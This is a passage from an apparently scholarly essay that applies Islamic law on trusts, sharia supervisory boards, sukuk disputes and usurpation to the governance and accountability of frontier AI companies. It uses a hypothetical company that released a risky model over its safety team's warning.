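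The charities' structures were much weaker. Trustees of the larger ones often had a mainly ceremonial role. Some founders had simply asked people they knew to become trustees. All the interviewees said they consulted the people they wanted to help before starting a project, but consultation about the charity's own strategy depended on its size and resources. In the survey, 58 percent of charities reported some form of religious oversight board, but the interviews suggested these arrangements were mostly informal. Only 54 percent of respondents agreed that their trustees were effective at reviewing their own performance.

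These numbers probably make the charities look better than they are, since most respondents who gave their job were trustees or senior managers judging their own organisations. The survey did not ask about shura, so the findings on consultation come only from 14 interviews. Still, a charity has no shareholders pressing for profit, and the people Ghafran and Yasmin met seem to have been sincere. If sincerity did not produce good oversight there, it is unlikely to be enough in a company. Part of the problem was that donors disliked paying for administration, and a large company would not have that excuse.

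Islamic banks have money, but some of their customers are still poorly protected. *Corporate governance in Islamic financial institutions* draws on interviews with 16 managers at 12 institutions in Kuwait, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. It starts from the observation that governance practices do not sufficiently address the rights of unrestricted investment account holders. These customers generally bear the investment risk, and they have a stronger claim on managers than almost any other stakeholder because they supplied the capital. Hamid complains that they have neither the protection of ordinary depositors nor the authority of shareholders. People who have no contract with a bank are unlikely to be better protected.

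### Who is a stakeholder in one AI release

The imaginary company in "Whether a company can be a trustee" released its model over the objections of its safety team, which had requested two months to stop the model from helping users break into hospital computers. Iqbal and Mirakhor do not discuss AI, but by their definition the company had many stakeholders on the day of the release.

| Stakeholder | What the release puts at risk | Dealings with the company |
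|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Their investment, if the company has to pay compensation | They own it |
| Employees, including the safety team | Their jobs, and any understanding that managers would act on warnings | Contracts and unwritten promises |
| Subscribers and businesses that build on the model | Their data, and a service they rely on | Contracts |
| The hospital | Its computers and records | None |
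| The hospital's patients | Their lives, health and privacy | None |
| Owners of other computers that the model could help to attack | The same kinds of loss as the hospital | Usually none |

The patients belong on the list even though a life is not property in the everyday sense. Iqbal and Mirakhor cite the sermon in which Muhammad declared people's lives, property and honour equally inviolable. The owners of other computers also belong on the list, because the definition requires only a risk, not an attack.

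Losing customers to the new model does not make a rival software company a stakeholder, since it had no right to keep them. Workers who lose their jobs to the model are a harder case. Any implicit promise of job security came from their own employer, so the AI company has not broken it. The workers might instead appeal to the community's prior claim on resources. Iqbal and Mirakhor say it is not enough for a person to gain while leaving others no worse off, which suggests the public should share in the company's gains. They do not say how large the share should be or whether a company owes it to these workers in particular.

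The two versions of Iqbal and Mirakhor's theory have different implications for the safety team's request. If the directors are trustees for everyone on the list, they have to weigh the hospital's safety against the subscribers' wish for a better model and the shareholders' wish for revenue, and a board that wanted an early release could probably make a case for it. If the directors may seek profit only within other people's rights, they can't use revenue to justify violating the hospital's rights, so this more modest duty would constrain the board more.

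This view still needs a threshold, because almost any useful product puts somebody at risk. Car makers know that some drivers will kill pedestrians, yet few people think they must stop selling cars. A jurist would have to decide how likely and how serious the danger must be before a release violates anyone's rights.

The hospital does not know that it is a stakeholder. Iqbal and Mirakhor would leave its protection to the law and the state. The hospital could sue after the attack, but only someone with the authority to demand the safety team's warning before the release could have kept its computers running.

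## Sharia supervisory boards and what they show about oversight

Since the 1970s, Islamic banks have given some of that authority to people inside the firm. A sharia supervisory board is a panel of jurists that rules on whether a financial institution's business complies with Islamic law, and a bank may need its approval before selling a new product. These boards are the main existing attempt to hold private companies to Islamic norms from within, so their record is the best available guide to what a similar body could do at an AI company.

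### From a new product to the annual report

Pakistan's rules are unusually detailed. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Shariah Governance Framework for Islamic Banking Institutions* (2025), in force since 1 January 2025, requires every Islamic bank to have a board of at least three sharia scholars. The bank's directors choose the scholars and set their pay, and the central bank must clear each appointment. One scholar, the resident member, normally works at the bank full-time and explains the board's rulings to staff.

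Suppose an Islamic bank wants to help a customer buy a car. It may not lend at interest, so it buys the car for 3 million rupees and sells it to the customer for 3.6 million, payable in instalments. The bank must own the car and bear the risk of losing it before selling it. Otherwise the extra 600,000 is hard to tell apart from interest.

The product team drafts the contracts and describes each step of the sale. The compliance department, whose head reports to the sharia board, reviews the papers and passes them to the board's scholars. The scholars may look at any of the bank's records and question its employees and advisers. They try to agree, but a majority can decide, and the chair breaks ties. If they refuse approval, the bank may not launch the product. The minutes record their reasons and any dissent, and the central bank receives a copy.

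Once the cars are on sale, the compliance department checks a sample of the bank's business, and a separate internal audit unit also does a review. Outside auditors report every year. The sharia board reads the findings and decides what the bank must correct. All its members sign an annual report, which must include any significant unresolved problems. The bank publishes this report in English and Urdu. The public does not see the outside auditors' report, because the central bank has told banks not to publish it "till further instructions".

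Suppose the auditors find that a branch sold ten cars before the bank had bought them. The bank may not keep the 6 million rupees of profit and ordinarily gives it to charity, which bankers call purification. Unlike liability (daman), purification does not compensate the victim. The customers who paid the money do not get it back, and the amount depends on what the bank gained. If an AI company gave away its profits from a model that criminals had used against a hospital, the hospital would still have to pay for its own repairs.

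### Who appoints the jurists and who can overrule them

Two international bodies write standards for sharia boards. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI) is based in Bahrain and dates from 1991. The Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB), which began work in 2003, writes mainly for central banks and other supervisors. *Centralisation of corporate governance framework for Islamic financial institutions* points out that firms may ignore both sets of standards unless a regulator adopts them.

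Most of the rules are recent. In December 2024, AAOIFI announced a revised governance framework, with separate new standards on how firms appoint boards, how boards work and how they report (AAOIFI, 2024). In its *Guiding Principles for Effective Supervision of Sharīʻah Governance* (2025), the IFSB asks supervisors to apply the principles by January 2027. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance Policy Document 2019* (2019) replaced a framework from 2010.

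| | AAOIFI | IFSB | Malaysia | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Shareholders, under its original standard | Left to each country, with clear written procedures | The bank's directors, with the central bank's approval | The bank's directors, with the central bank's clearance |
| Independence | No directors or large shareholders, under its original standard | The firm reports members' pay and outside posts to the supervisor | A scholar may serve only one Islamic bank at a time | Up to three banks per scholar, and only one from 2028 |
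| Binding force | Binding on the firm, under its original standard | Binding on the firm | Directors must give due regard to the committee's decisions | Binding on the bank |
| National board | Encouraged | Optional | A council at the central bank, whose rulings also bind the courts | A committee at the central bank, whose rulings prevail |

In Malaysia and Pakistan, a regulator backs the board. A Pakistani bank cannot dismiss a scholar mid-term without the central bank's approval, and its directors must first give the scholar a hearing. Scholars may serve two consecutive three-year terms and must then stay off the board for three years, although current members may finish their terms and serve two more. Malaysia's Islamic Financial Services Act of 2013 requires a bank that discovers a breach to stop the business involved at once and tell the central bank, and serious offenders can go to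 prison.

A national sharia board has a different job from a firm's own board. Pakistan's has seven members, including an accountant and a lawyer, and helps to settle disagreements between banks' boards, according to the State Bank of Pakistan's *Shariah Advisory Committee* page. Al Bulooshi (2019) argues that such boards could limit themselves to making practice consistent across a country. Dawn, reporting on AAOIFI's draft standard for national boards, described the boards' functions as "largely advisory and reactive". IFSB also addresses inconsistency within firms. It wants them to record how they obtained each ruling and disclose the reasons, so that they cannot quietly shop around for a favourable jurist.

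These rules need somebody to enforce them. In *Strengthening Corporate Governance Regime for Islamic Banks in Pakistan*, Ayaz and Mansoori (2017) examined the framework that Pakistan issued in 2015 and knew of nobody who had been punished for breaking it. Mansoori was well placed to hear of any punishment because he was the resident scholar at an Islamic bank. In a November 2024 circular, the State Bank of Pakistan warned that banks that breach the new framework are liable to penalties under the country's banking law.

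Ayaz and Mansoori also read Muhammad's warning to Abu Dharr, that public office is a trust, as covering every position of authority, because the word Muhammad used for authority is unqualified. On their reading, a bank's directors and chief executive are trustees of their powers as well as of the money, and appointing an incompetent person is itself a breach of trust. This is one of the few explicit extensions of the saying to private office. It relies heavily on one unqualified word in a conversation about a government post, though bank directors, like Abu Dharr, do need someone to appoint them.

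### Busy scholars and what the studies measure

Few people know both Islamic jurisprudence and modern finance well, so the same scholars sit on many boards. In *The Small World of Islamic Finance* (2011), Murat Ünal counted 1,141 board positions. The twenty busiest scholars held 619 of them, or 54 percent, and the top ten held 450. Nizam Yaquby, a Bahraini scholar who is now deputy chairman of IFSB's own sharia board, held 85.

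If each of those 85 bodies met four times a year, as Pakistan requires of its banks' boards, Yaquby would have had 340 meetings a year. Some of the positions were with investment funds or standard-setters and probably took less time, but nobody can read the contracts of 85 institutions with much care. A scholar who sits on the boards of rival banks may also be judging competing versions of the same product. Ünal's figures are fifteen years old, and some countries have since tightened their limits on seats. Pakistan's limit covers only banks in Pakistan, so a scholar can still hold seats abroad.

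Studies of the effects of sharia boards mostly measure the banks' finances. Mollah and Zaman (2015), in *Shari'ah supervision, corporate governance and performance*, compared 86 Islamic banks with 86 conventional ones between 2005 and 2011. Sharia boards were associated with better performance where they had a supervisory role, but made a negligible difference where they only gave advice. Safiullah and Shamsuddin (2018), in *Risk in Islamic banking and corporate governance*, found that Islamic banks with larger and more academically qualified sharia boards had lower operational and insolvency risk. In an analysis of Gulf banks, Alatassi reports that adding Western governance practices to Islamic ones can make a bank more stable.

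The first of these findings supports giving boards real power, though well-run banks may be more willing to accept a strong board. None of the three shows that boards make banks obey Islamic law, let alone treat people well. A bank can be profitable and far from insolvency while breaking its own jurists' rules. Compliance is harder to study because most of the evidence comes from the banks and their boards. IFSB wants firms to report every breach to the supervisor, however small, which would eventually give researchers better data.

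### Usmani's criticism of sukuk

Two disputes over sukuk, often called Islamic bonds, reveal more than the statistics about how boards perform under pressure. An ordinary bond is a loan at interest, whereas the buyer of a sukuk is supposed to own a share of some property or business and accept whatever return it earns.

In 2007 Muhammad Taqi Usmani, the Pakistani jurist who defends the legal personality of companies, was chairman of AAOIFI's sharia board. In *Sukuk and Their Contemporary Applications*, he argued that many sukuk on the market were effectively bonds. News agencies reported his estimate that about 85 percent of Gulf sukuk did not comply with Islamic law.

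In the structure he criticised, investors put up $100 million for a business that the issuing company manages, with an expected return of 6 percent a year. If the business earns $9 million in a year, the manager keeps the extra $3 million as a bonus. If it earns $4 million, the manager lends the investors the missing $2 million. At the end, the manager buys the business back for $100 million, even if it is worth only $70 million. The investors therefore receive 6 percent a year and all their capital, as bondholders would. In a genuine mudaraba, they would bear the $30 million loss.

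Sharia boards had approved these deals. Usmani explained that jurists had made concessions while Islamic banks were few and weak, expecting the banks to move towards real risk-sharing as they grew. He thought they had instead moved closer to conventional banks.

AAOIFI's sharia board met three times and issued a resolution in February 2008 requiring that holders of tradable sukuk really own the underlying assets. A manager may not promise to lend investors the difference when earnings fall short, or to buy the assets back at their original price, but may agree to buy them at market value. AAOIFI's board also told other sharia boards to examine the contracts and follow how a deal works in practice, as well as approve its structure, which suggests that some had only been approving the structure.

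Sukuk sales fell by more than half in 2008, but the financial crisis happened in the same year, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the resolution. AAOIFI had also made an exception for leases, and many later issuers used them. A company that sells a building to investors and rents it back may still promise to buy it at the original price, provided that it is not also their manager or partner.

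This was a real correction that went against the commercial interests of the firms that employ jurists. But it came from a standard-setter, after investors had bought billions of dollars' worth of certificates that individual boards had approved.

### Dana Gas

Dana Gas, an energy company in the United Arab Emirates, sold $1 billion of mudaraba sukuk in 2007. It failed to repay them on time in 2012 and replaced them with new ones in 2013. In June 2017, with about $700 million due that October, the company announced that its sukuk were unlawful. It said Islamic finance had developed since it issued them, and that its lawyers now considered them contrary to sharia and therefore to UAE law. It offered investors new certificates that would pay less than half as much.

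The sukuk contained a promise to buy out the investors at a fixed price, which AAOIFI had ruled out for mudaraba five years before the 2013 exchange. The company's legal argument was therefore defensible, but it raised the argument only when it was short of money, and jurists had certified the sukuk when investors bought them.

The company asked a court in Sharjah, its home emirate, to declare the sukuk unlawful. But English law governed the promise to buy the investors out, and in November 2017 the High Court in London held the promise enforceable even if the mudaraba contract was invalid in the UAE. The two sides settled in 2018, before the Sharjah court had ruled on the main question. Investors could sell at a discount or take new sukuk that paid 4 percent.

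Even if Dana Gas was right about the sukuk, private trust law would not have let it keep the money. Without the fixed price, it would still have been managing other people's capital and would have owed them whatever that capital had become. The company was using a rule against guaranteed profit to bargain down its debts.

The IFSB standard now covers cases like this. It applies to the sukuk that ordinary companies issue, but not to the rest of their business. Companies should have a plan for a security that turns out not to comply, and a supervisor may restrict their future sales. The standard does not specify who bears the loss. The investors needed a contract and a court to settle that, and the jurists' certificate did not help them against the company.

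### Checking the form and missing the harm

The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal (2006), in *Islamic Finance*, calls much of the industry's work "Shari'a arbitrage". Banks take a conventional product, rearrange it into contracts that jurists will accept, and charge customers for the extra steps. On this view, a board can spend weeks reviewing the order in which a bank buys and sells a car without asking whether the customer can afford it. When Abdullah and Asutay complain that Islamic banks neglected their social aims, they are partly criticizing what the banks' boards chose to examine.

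The rules support the critics on this point. Pakistan's outside auditors assess whether a bank's financial arrangements, contracts and transactions comply with sharia. The IFSB defines the risk as one to the institution, from breaking sharia rules in its products and services. Boards do consider what a business does when they screen investments, and they exclude businesses such as breweries, but a polluting cement works with the right contracts could pass.

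Defenders reply that form matters. Verse 2:275 of the Qur'an rejects the claim that trade is just like usury, stating that God has permitted trade and forbidden usury. If the car burns before the bank sells it, the bank loses 3 million rupees, which a lender would not. Defenders add that consumer protection and pollution are matters for other laws and officials.

The first reply works for the car but not for the sukuk of 2007, because their contracts put ownership on paper and then removed its risks. The industry's most senior jurist made this criticism. The second reply depends on other officials doing their part. Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, has tried to widen the boards' influence. Slides in its *Shariah Governance Framework* (2021) describe a move from checking compliance towards aligning a firm's strategy with sharia. That involves jurists in more of the firm's decisions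 without changing what counts as a breach.

The other main criticism is that firms pay the scholars who supervise them. A jurist who rejects too many products may not be reappointed, and a bank can look for someone more accommodating. Defenders reply that companies also pay their auditors and lawyers, that a scholar's living depends on a reputation for honesty, and that somebody has to pay. The comparison with auditors offers limited reassurance, since Enron's auditors approved its accounts until shortly before it collapsed. Classical jurists were stricter about people who control their own supervision. Al-Marghinani would not let the founder of a waqf exempt himself from removal by a judge, whatever the deed said.

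Pakistan's rule on dismissal helps, but a bank may still decline to renew a scholar's term if it gives the central bank its reasons. The limit on seats gives scholars more time to read each bank's contracts, but it also makes them more dependent on each bank. A scholar who may serve only one bank has much more to fear from its directors than a scholar with 85 positions. Paying boards from a levy that the regulator collects would remove this problem, but none of the four sets of rules requires it.

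### A board that could stop an AI release

Most writers on sharia boards have had no reason to apply this record to AI companies. A board with the powers of a Pakistani sharia board could have changed the outcome at the imaginary AI company whose directors voted five to two to release a model despite the safety team's warning. The company would have needed the board's approval before the release, the board could have demanded the safety team's warning, and the five directors could not have overruled the board. The board would also have had to write down its reasons, so a regulator could have checked later whether it had taken the warning seriously.

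A sharia board overseeing an AI company would need a much wider mandate than reviewing contracts. If it reviewed only the subscription terms, it would find that they charge no interest and approve the model. Even with a wider mandate, the board would lack a settled rule to apply. Jurists agree that interest is forbidden and argue about which deals contain it, but they have not agreed on how much danger to third parties makes releasing a model unlawful.

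Access is a harder problem. A jurist can read a bank's contract for a car and know what it obliges the bank to do, but a board would have to test an AI model to learn what it will do, because nobody can tell from reading the billions of numbers inside it. Testing takes engineers, computing power and time before the release. Pakistan lets Sharia boards bring in lawyers, accountants and economists as non-voting advisers. At an AI company, the disputed question would often be technical, and voting members who could not follow the answer would end up approving whatever the board's advisers, or the company's, told them. Some outside evaluators already test models before release, on terms they negotiate with the companies (see "What giving account would require of an AI company").

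Approval before launch would not be enough either, because a company may alter a model or connect it to new tools after people have started using it. A car contract, by contrast, stays the same once signed. The sampling and audits that follow a bank's product launch are therefore as useful a precedent as the veto.

An Islamic bank also has a commercial reason to accept a Sharia board's oversight, because customers who want to avoid interest will only use a bank that jurists have approved. Most people who pay for an AI model have never asked whether a jurist approved it, so an AI company would lose little by refusing a Sharia board, unless a government or a large investor insisted on one.

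### One board for many companies

Iqbal and Mirakhor propose a single board for the whole economic system instead of a sharia board in every company, which they call "not efficient" because all firms need only one set of governance rules. The single board, with scholars of sharia, economics, finance and commercial law, would see that rules are defined and enforced and that firms meet their obligations to all stakeholders.

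A system-wide board would not depend on any one company for its fees, and a company could not choose a more lenient one instead. But Iqbal and Mirakhor do not say who would appoint it or how it would enforce its decisions, and their proposed membership includes nobody who could test a model. It would also learn about a product later than a board inside the firm would. Malaysia and Pakistan use both, with a national body to set the rules and a board in each bank to apply them. The argument from efficiency is weaker still for frontier AI, since there are few such companies and each can easily afford a board.

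AbuTaleb and colleagues propose filling that gap with a consortium of Muslim scholars, technologists and legal experts that would set standards, audit AI systems and argue for better policy. They describe it in a few sentences of their conclusion and do not explain who would pay for it, what it could do if a system failed an audit, or why a company would give it access.

The consortium could set standards and argue for policy without anyone's permission. For example, it could publish what a company should have tested before release and who should see the results. It could also test models already on sale, as any customer can, but harm such as the failure of the hospital's computers may already have happened by then. To audit a model before release, it would need the company's consent or a law requiring the audit. If companies paid for the audits, the consortium would soon have the same problem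 with fees as the banks' jurists.

The consortium's best source of leverage may be investors. A Gulf state fund, for instance, could make an audit by the consortium a condition of its next investment in Anthropic or OpenAI. The audit would then be a contract term that a court could enforce, whatever the company's directors believe. But if the fund had only a small stake, the company might prefer to take another investor's money.

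## Whether power over people creates a trust without appointment

A Gulf fund can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for an audit because it has money to withhold. The hospital in the imaginary case has no such leverage, and it never appointed the AI company to do anything. If the company still holds its power as a trust, the trust must come from something other than appointment. Islamic law recognises trusts that arise without appointment, but nearly all of them concern property, which is easier to give back than power.

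### The argument as a legal analogy

A jurist who wanted to extend the ruler's trust to AI companies by qiyas would have to fill in four parts:

- Settled case: a ruler, who holds public office as a trust.
- New case: a frontier AI company, meaning its directors and anyone who controls them.
- Effective cause: whatever makes the ruler a trustee and is also true of the company.
- Ruling: whoever has this power must use it for the benefit of the people under it and answer for how he uses it.

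Public office is a firmer basis for analogy than the liability of craftsmen, which critics rejected. Muhammad himself called public office a trust when he warned Abu Dharr against it. The ruling needs careful wording because in private law, being a trustee mainly means not having to pay for accidents, and nobody who makes this argument wants to extend that exemption to AI companies.

The main difficulty is identifying the effective cause. Jurists often do this by elimination (*al-sabr wa-l-taqsim*), listing the features that might explain a ruling and discarding any that the ruling does not depend on. The candidates here are appointment, holding what is not one's own, effective control over people, and public benefit. A caliph who came to office properly has all four, so the useful cases are those that lack at least one.

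### Trusts that no owner created

Suppose a storm blows a neighbour's carpet into Ahmed's courtyard. Under the Majalla's book on *Trust and Trusteeship*, Ahmed holds the carpet on trust, even though he and his neighbour have no contract of deposit. WikiShia's *Shari'a Trust* adds Shi'i examples, such as a shopkeeper whose customer overpays by mistake, or someone who recovers stolen goods from a thief. Some jurists call these "legal trusts" because the holder has permission from the law rather than from the owner.

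Someone who picks up a purse in the street to return it is a trustee. He must make the find known and hold the purse until the owner appears and proves that it is his. If he picks it up to keep it for himself, he is a usurper, someone who takes and keeps another person's property without permission, and he owes the owner its value even if it is lost through no fault of his. He has the same control over the purse in both cases, so whether he is a trustee depends on what he intends to do with it.

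Ahmed became a trustee without his neighbour's consent or knowledge, so a trust does not need an appointment by the person it benefits. It may still need some authority, since the law permitted Ahmed to hold the carpet. A defender of appointment could say that AI companies lack even this authority. Company law lets people form a business and sell software, but it does not authorise them to hold anything on the public's behalf. Yet this lack of authority may not free them from a trustee's duties, because the man who kept the purse has no authority either and his duties are heavier than Ahmed's.

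### Missing permission makes the duties heavier

The Majalla illustrates the point with a customer in a china shop. If he picks up a cup with the shopkeeper's permission and accidentally drops it, he owes nothing for that cup, though he must pay for any others it breaks. If he picked it up without permission, he must pay for the first cup too. A guest may drink from a glass he finds in the house because his host's permission is implied, but if the host told him not to touch it and he drops it, he must pay.

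If someone leaves goods in front of a shopkeeper and he says nothing, he becomes their keeper. But silence does not count as permission to use someone's property. A man who asks to borrow a horse, gets no answer from the owner, and takes it anyway is a usurper. By the same rule, an AI company could not argue that the public had accepted its growing role by not objecting.

Trustees whom no owner appointed may also have to do more than a depositary, who can wait until the owner asks for his property. WikiShia reports that some Shi'i jurists require the holder of a legal trust to return it immediately, without waiting for a demand, even if this causes him difficulty. They treat a holder who delays as a usurper. Others require him only to tell the owner and make the property available. Until then he may use it only as far as returning it requires, and if he cannot reach the owner or a representative,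 he must deliver it to the religious authority. IslamQA similarly advises someone who has seized property and can no longer identify its owner to hand it to the governor or give it to charity on the owner's behalf.

The rules also protect owners who cannot look after themselves. Under the Majalla's *Compensation in respect to use*, a man who lives in someone else's house without a contract does not ordinarily owe rent, but he owes an estimated rent if the house belongs to a child or a waqf.

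Property law therefore gives little support to an executive who says that nobody appointed her company. Someone who holds property without permission may have to pay for accidental damage to it, and may have to come forward before anyone asks. By extension, an AI company that knew its model could break into hospital computers would have to warn hospitals without waiting to be asked. It is harder to say what returning the power would involve. When nobody can find the owner of lost property, it goes to a public authority. This suggests, though the analogy is distant, that decisions the public never delegated belong with a public body.

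### The ruler who took power by force

A usurping ruler is a closer comparison, because he took power over people. *Islamic Legal Opinion On Governance-Power Relation* defines the ruler's office as a contract of mutual consent and election, "without any force and coercion", so in theory there should be no usurping rulers. But many Muslim rulers did take power by force, and jurists had to decide what to do about them.

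Muzakkir (2022), in *Tradition and Modernity in the Ulama's Discourse on Usurpation of Power*, studies three forms of usurpation: a military coup, domination of a ruler who keeps his title, and seizure of a province. He finds that jurists accepted usurpers to avoid discord and to keep the sharia in effect. By the end of the nineteenth century, almost all Sunni scholars treated force as a third way of becoming ruler. Al-Mawardi's conditional recognition of provincial usurpers reflected his own time, when, as *Istilāʾ* explains, the Abbasid caliphate was in decline and the Buyids and Seljuks were gaining power.

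Recognizing a usurper as ruler did not cancel his duties. According to an essay on the website Salaam, Ibn Jama'a insisted that any ruler, however abominable, was there to implement the sharia and wage jihad. It would be odd if a ruler's duties came only from appointment, because a general who stormed the capital would then owe his subjects less than a caliph they had accepted, and he would have a good reason never to ask for their consent.

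A usurper's duties seem to have come with his power. Jurists told usurpers what they owed as a condition of recognising them, or while recognising them reluctantly, so recognition should not be treated as a late appointment that created those duties.

A usurping ruler acquires duties and much of the authority of office, while a usurper of property acquires only duties. This difference matters for companies. If a man sells a horse he seized, the sale is void, and IslamQA applies the same rule to everything else a usurper does with seized property. But if a usurping ruler appoints a judge, jurists generally let the judge's decisions stand, because cancelling every marriage and inheritance that passed through the courts would punish the ruler's subjects.

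Some later jurists recognised usurpers and unjust rulers with more reservations. Islamic Law Blog's *Egypt is Empty of Rulers* (2024) describes Maliki scholars of the Ottoman period who accepted unjust rulers to prevent bloodshed but sometimes contested their decisions, even when those decisions broke no rule of sharia. They argued that an unjust ruler was as good as non-existent, so his authority passed to the Muslim community. They used the argument selectively and did not mean it as a call to arms.

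### Which causes reach a company

Appointment covers only part of what an AI company does. Shareholders elect directors, who become trustees for the shareholders. A government that hires the company to sort benefit claims appoints it as an agent for that task. Neither appointment covers the company's power over the general public. The case of the usurping ruler suggests that the company may still hold that power as a trust. The case of the finder is weaker evidence, since what creates a trust over found property need not create one over people.

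AI companies clearly hold some things that belong to others, but this makes them trustees only to a limited extent. A company that stores users' conversations and files received them for a purpose and can fairly be called their keeper. But it may also have trained its models on work that nobody gave it. AbuTaleb and colleagues complain that developers often scrape copyrighted, sacred and personal material without consent, and note that Islamic law generally forbids benefiting from other people's property or labour without permission. If they are right, a company that uses material taken this way is more like a usurper than a trustee.

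Under the Majalla's *Wrongful Appropriation and Destruction*, someone who seizes wheat and grinds it into flour must compensate the owner but keeps the flour. An AI company might accept a similar rule that let it pay for the books and keep the model. But the comparison is loose, because usurpation under the Majalla means taking and keeping property, or depriving the owner of his power to deal with it. A novelist whose book went into the training data still has the book and can still sell it. She may have a good claim, but it would probably need another basis. The hospital, which supplied neither conversations nor novels, has no claim on this ground.

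A test of effective control could reach much further. Fadel thinks Islamic fiduciary law ended up with this test, and it explains why a guardian owes duties to a child who never chose him. In secular writing, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly describes fiduciary relationships as ones in which one party "exercises discretionary judgment over interests central to another party's welfare". A jurist who adopted this test would need to show that the company has a real choice about how to act and that something important to another person depends on that choice. He should probably also require that the other person cannot easily refuse or go elsewhere, since otherwise a good cook would count as a trustee for his regular customers.

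Guardians and rulers normally have legal authority as well as control, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them trustees. A kidnapper has complete control over his captive, but nobody calls him her guardian. He owes her release, and managing her affairs wisely in the meantime would not make up for keeping her. AI companies should use their power well if it is like a guardian's, but give it up if it is like the kidnapper's, or like the hold a man has on a purse he pocketed meaning to keep it. Calling the power a trust assumes that somebody may lawfully hold it.

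Another case in the Majalla shows that public benefit alone neither gives a person authority nor excuses him from liability. A man stops a fire from spreading down a street by pulling down a house without the owner's permission. If the authorities ordered him to do so, he owes the owner nothing. If he acted on his own initiative, he must pay for the house, although he may have saved the rest of the street. A company that builds a dangerous technology because it expects a less careful rival to build it otherwise is in much the same position. Even if it is right about the rival, it is still liable for the damage it causes.

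### Who has made the extension

Writers who apply amanah to AI mostly skip these questions. The field is young, and *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur’anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah* reported in 2025 that nobody had yet systematically developed a framework for AI ethics from the Qur'an.

AbuTaleb and colleagues come closest to a claim about companies. They describe developers and executives as shepherds who must fulfil a "divine trust" and do more than avoid legal liability. The right way to test this claim is to verify that the case falls under the legal category, a step that Ibn Taymiyya, whom they quote, called "the essence of ijtihad", or independent legal reasoning. They take this step carefully when they ask whether a machine that answers religious questions is issuing rulings or only passing them on. They conclude that it can at best pass them on, because it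 lacks the understanding that issuing a ruling requires. They never ask whether an executive who shapes what billions think is a shepherd in the sense that a ruler is.

Reach is a poor candidate for the effective cause of a trust. A television preacher may influence millions of viewers without being their trustee in law, but a guardian is a trustee even for a single orphan, who cannot escape the guardian's decisions.

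TRT World Research Centre's *Governing the Algorithm* draws a political conclusion from the Yaqeen Institute's ethical framework. It treats the framework and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* as answers to unchecked corporate dominance, and it objects that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI dictate safety standards without democratic accountability. This demand for public control goes well beyond telling executives that God will question them. The paper does not supply the missing legal step, though one can object to unaccountable power without first proving that it is held as a trust.

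*Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025), written with Indonesia in mind, gives amanah unusually practical content. In its account, developers, policymakers and organisations that use AI should keep systems secure and explain honestly how their algorithms work. Developers must also mark AI-generated content with watermarks nobody can alter. These rules may be sensible, but the paper does not argue that a developer is a trustee. It derives a technical requirement from the value of honesty, and the same requirement could follow from the ordinary ban on deception.

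Others rely on al-Ghazali (d. 1111), a theologian who wrote about the virtues of both rulers and ordinary believers. Serevan (2025), in *Al-Ghazali’s principle of trust (Amanah) as a framework for ethical AI governance in organizations*, draws values such as sincerity and accountability from his work and matches them with modern standards, including the European Union's AI Act. In Serevan's model, leaders who have amanah set up policies and oversight, which lead people to trust the AI systems. Serevan recommends audit trails and AI systems that can explain their decisions, and acknowledges that the paper has no empirical evidence.

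This account of a good leader applies equally to the head of a hospital or a shoe company, and it gives outsiders no claim on a leader who lacks the virtue. Serevan also describes amanah as fulfilling obligations without needing supervision. That quality is attractive in an executive, but it can't replace supervision, because outsiders can't tell which executives have it. The managers and trustees of Muslim charities in Britain were sincere, but their oversight was often weak.

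*Conscience after Code* (Rehman and Khalid, 2026) mainly argues that conscience has priority over regulation, because audits and regulations govern what people can observe, while God-consciousness restrains people even when nobody is watching. Rehman and Khalid would keep regulation but consider it fragile without morally serious people to carry it out. *Al-Istikhlāf framework in the age of artificial intelligence* (Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz, 2025) starts from stewardship, addresses humanity in general, and urges Muslims to shape how AI develops and not just consume it. Neither paper tries to show that a company is accountable to the public.

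The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abdurrahman gives trusteeship a much larger place in his ethics. *Unlocking the Covenant in the Quran* (2025) describes his view that a covenant with God makes every human being a witness and trustee. Supporters of applying his ethics to AI prefer it to legal maxims, which jurists developed to solve problems in law. They chose not to make a legal analogy, so it would be unfair to fault them for not completing one. But a trust held by every human being does not distinguish AI companies from anyone else, and moving away from law gives up the part of the tradition that has remedies.

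All these writers support the weak claim that people who build AI will answer to God for how they use their power. None of them argues for an enforceable public trust by analogy with a settled case that has the same effective cause.

### Objections and replies

The shepherd hadith covers everyone, including a servant who looks after his master's goods. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite it again in their discussion of liability to show that every individual is accountable. It may therefore prove no more about an executive than about her driver. An executive has a larger flock and far more to answer for, but that increases what she must answer for before God and doesn't create a court in which to question her. Rulers' legal duties came from other rules, such as the one that ties their acts to their subjects' benefit. The hadith does at least show that a shepherd need not be appointed by the flock,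 since it makes a mother answerable for children who did not appoint her.

Companies can also point out that they own their models and computers. The Majalla limits an owner's liability for what happens on his own property. If a man digs a well on his own land and a neighbour's animal falls in, he owes nothing, although he would have to pay if he had dug it in a public road without permission. But an owner must pay if his wall collapses onto a neighbour's house and someone with the right to warn him had done so in time for him to take it down. Only the people who live in the house have that right, but if the wall leans over a public highway, anyone may give the warning.

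The rule about the wall would suit a safety team's warning fairly well, but it only requires the owner not to ignore a known danger and does not make the owner a trustee. A better reply to the objection is that the trust would cover any power the company has to decide important matters for other people, not the model itself. A caliph could own his palace, but on al-Kasani's account the authority his judges exercised belonged to the Muslims. By the same reasoning, a company can own its data centres without owning that power. If the company has no such power, the objection succeeds, and the company is just an owner using its property.

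Users' agreement to a company's terms does not by itself settle what the company owes them, because permission often creates a trust. A customer is a trustee of the shopkeeper's cup because he holds it with the shopkeeper's permission. The company's duty depends on what users agreed to. Someone who buys a loaf is paying for bread, whereas someone who tells an AI assistant about her debts and asks what to do is relying on its advice. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* notes that developers design assistants that offer advice, companionship or support to appear to act for the user, and that such assistants solicit reliance. A company that sells an assistant in this way has a weak case for disclaiming any duty in the small print. Its case is stronger for a tool that formats spreadsheets. In either case, users' consent does not settle what the company owes the hospital, which did not agree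 to the terms.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be dangerous if it were ignored: calling companies trustees may lend them a ruler's authority.

 

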